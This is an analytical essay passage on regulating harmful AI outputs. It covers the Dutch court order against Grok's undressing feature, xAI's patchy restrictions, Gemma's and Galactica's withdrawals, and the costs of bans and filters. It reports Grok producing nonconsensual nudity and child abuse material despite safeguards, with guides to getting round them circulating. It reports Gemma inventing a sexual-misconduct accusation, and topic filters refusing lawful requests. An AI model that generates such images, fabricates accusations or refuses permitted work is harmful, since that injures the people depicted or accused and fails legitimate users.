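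A Dutch court restricted Grok's undressing function eight months before the ban took effect. Offlimits, a non-profit that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two companies that run X. Offlimits says its claim relied on privacy law, the GDPR, the DSA and Dutch criminal and civil law. The Amsterdam court heard the urgent case on 12 March 2026 and ruled two weeks later.

Unlike German injunctions against single statements, the order is aimed at what the system can do. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarises its main parts:

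- Grok may not be used to undress people living in the Netherlands, partly or fully, without their explicit permission.
- The companies may not make or distribute child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands.
- X may not offer Grok on its platform as long as people can still use it to generate the illegal material.

xAI's lawyers argued that nobody could guarantee the prevention of all abuse and that the company should not be punished for what malicious users did. They also pointed to the restrictions introduced in January. But Offlimits had made a video of a naked person with Grok shortly before the hearing, as Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images* reports. For the judge, this was enough to cast reasonable doubt on the restrictions.

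The Dutch order is stricter than the AI Act's ban in one respect. Under the AI Act, xAI needs reasonable and adequate safeguards, and an occasional failure does not necessarily put it in breach. The Dutch court looked at whether the companies had made the material impossible to generate, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. xAI could therefore satisfy the AI Office and still owe penalties under the Amsterdam court's order.

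Reports differ on where the order applies. The Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) describes a ban "in the Netherlands", while Offlimits (2026) says that Grok may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world, because it does not check where the person in a photograph lives. Offlimits is right in practice, since a user in Brazil can upload a picture of someone from Utrecht. But the order protects people living in the Netherlands, and xAI could in theory comply by finding a reliable way to recognise them.

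The penalty is €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million, which a company would reach after 100 days. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) says the cap applies to each of the three companies separately, so the total could reach €30 million. Even €30 million is small for a group of this size, so the threat of losing Grok on X is probably the stronger incentive.

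### Withdrawals without an order

#### Grok's image restrictions

xAI and X restricted Grok's images in January 2026 only after a worldwide outcry. The photo-editing feature had launched on 29 December. At first the chatbot itself posted about gaps in its safeguards and Musk joked about the images, writes Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, said X took twelve hours to remove a fake image of her as a child.

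X took 11 days to limit the feature to paying users. Charging for access means fewer people can misuse a tool and makes them easier to identify, but it does not make the tool safer.

The tighter restrictions that followed only partly worked. Offlimits' video showed in March that Grok could still produce nudity. In June, Clubic reported that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. xAI had not removed these images, but some may have been older, so they are not evidence of how often the restrictions failed in June.

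Lack of staff may be part of the explanation. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

#### Gemma and Galactica

Google acted much faster with Gemma, its family of models with published weights. In late October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days, Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for developers, and said it had never meant Gemma to answer factual questions from the public.

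This stopped casual visitors from asking Gemma about the senator. But the model still tended to invent accusations, developers could still use it through Google's programming interface, and anyone could still download the weights.

An older example is Galactica, a model Meta released in November 2022 to help scientists summarise research and write articles. Users showed that it produced authoritative-sounding nonsense, including a history of bears in space. Meta took the public demonstration offline after three days but left the weights available to researchers.

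In both cases the company removed the easiest way to access the model, which quickly ended the bad publicity. A withdrawal like Gemma's would mean fewer patients saw the accusation against the surgeon, but chatbots that other companies had built on the model could keep repeating it.

### What withdrawal costs

The harm done by suspending a model or feature depends mainly on how much lawful use it stops along with the illegal content. If one ChatGPT answer in a million is illegal, as assumed earlier, suspending its search function for a month would prevent about 1,600 illegal answers and 1.59 billion lawful ones. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample of Grok images, software classed almost two-thirds as sexualised. Not all of those were illegal, but disabling Grok's image feature would have stopped far fewer harmless uses for each harmful one than suspending ChatGPT's search would.

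Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated in 2023 that Italy's ChatGPT ban cut the output of Italian programmers on GitHub by about half in the first two working days, after which it recovered. They also found that more people used tools to get round the block. In their later analysis, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. A four-week ban is weak evidence of how much harm a permanent one would do, but it does suggest that many users will look for a way round.

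Topic filters are cheaper, but they block some lawful requests. A filter against sexual images, for example, may block a medical illustration. Companies that fear large fines have a reason to accept such errors, because refusing a lawful request rarely leads to a lawsuit.

Retiring a model also affects people who have done nothing wrong. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the model back for paying customers within days. A business that has tested its customer-service bot on one version may have to repeat those tests on the next.

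Some products reach the EU late or not at all. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after the Irish data protection authority asked for more information. In 2024, Meta postponed the EU launch of its AI assistant over a dispute about training on Europeans' posts, and it launched the assistant there in March 2025. Meta also excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for some Llama models that can process images.

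Europeans lose something during such delays, but the delays are weak evidence that the rules are too strict. Google used the extra months to add privacy information and controls to Bard. Companies also have a reason to blame regulation for a late launch, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the product was ready. A delay of a few months is easier to reverse than the release of a feature like Grok's photo editor, which produced millions of images in less than two weeks.
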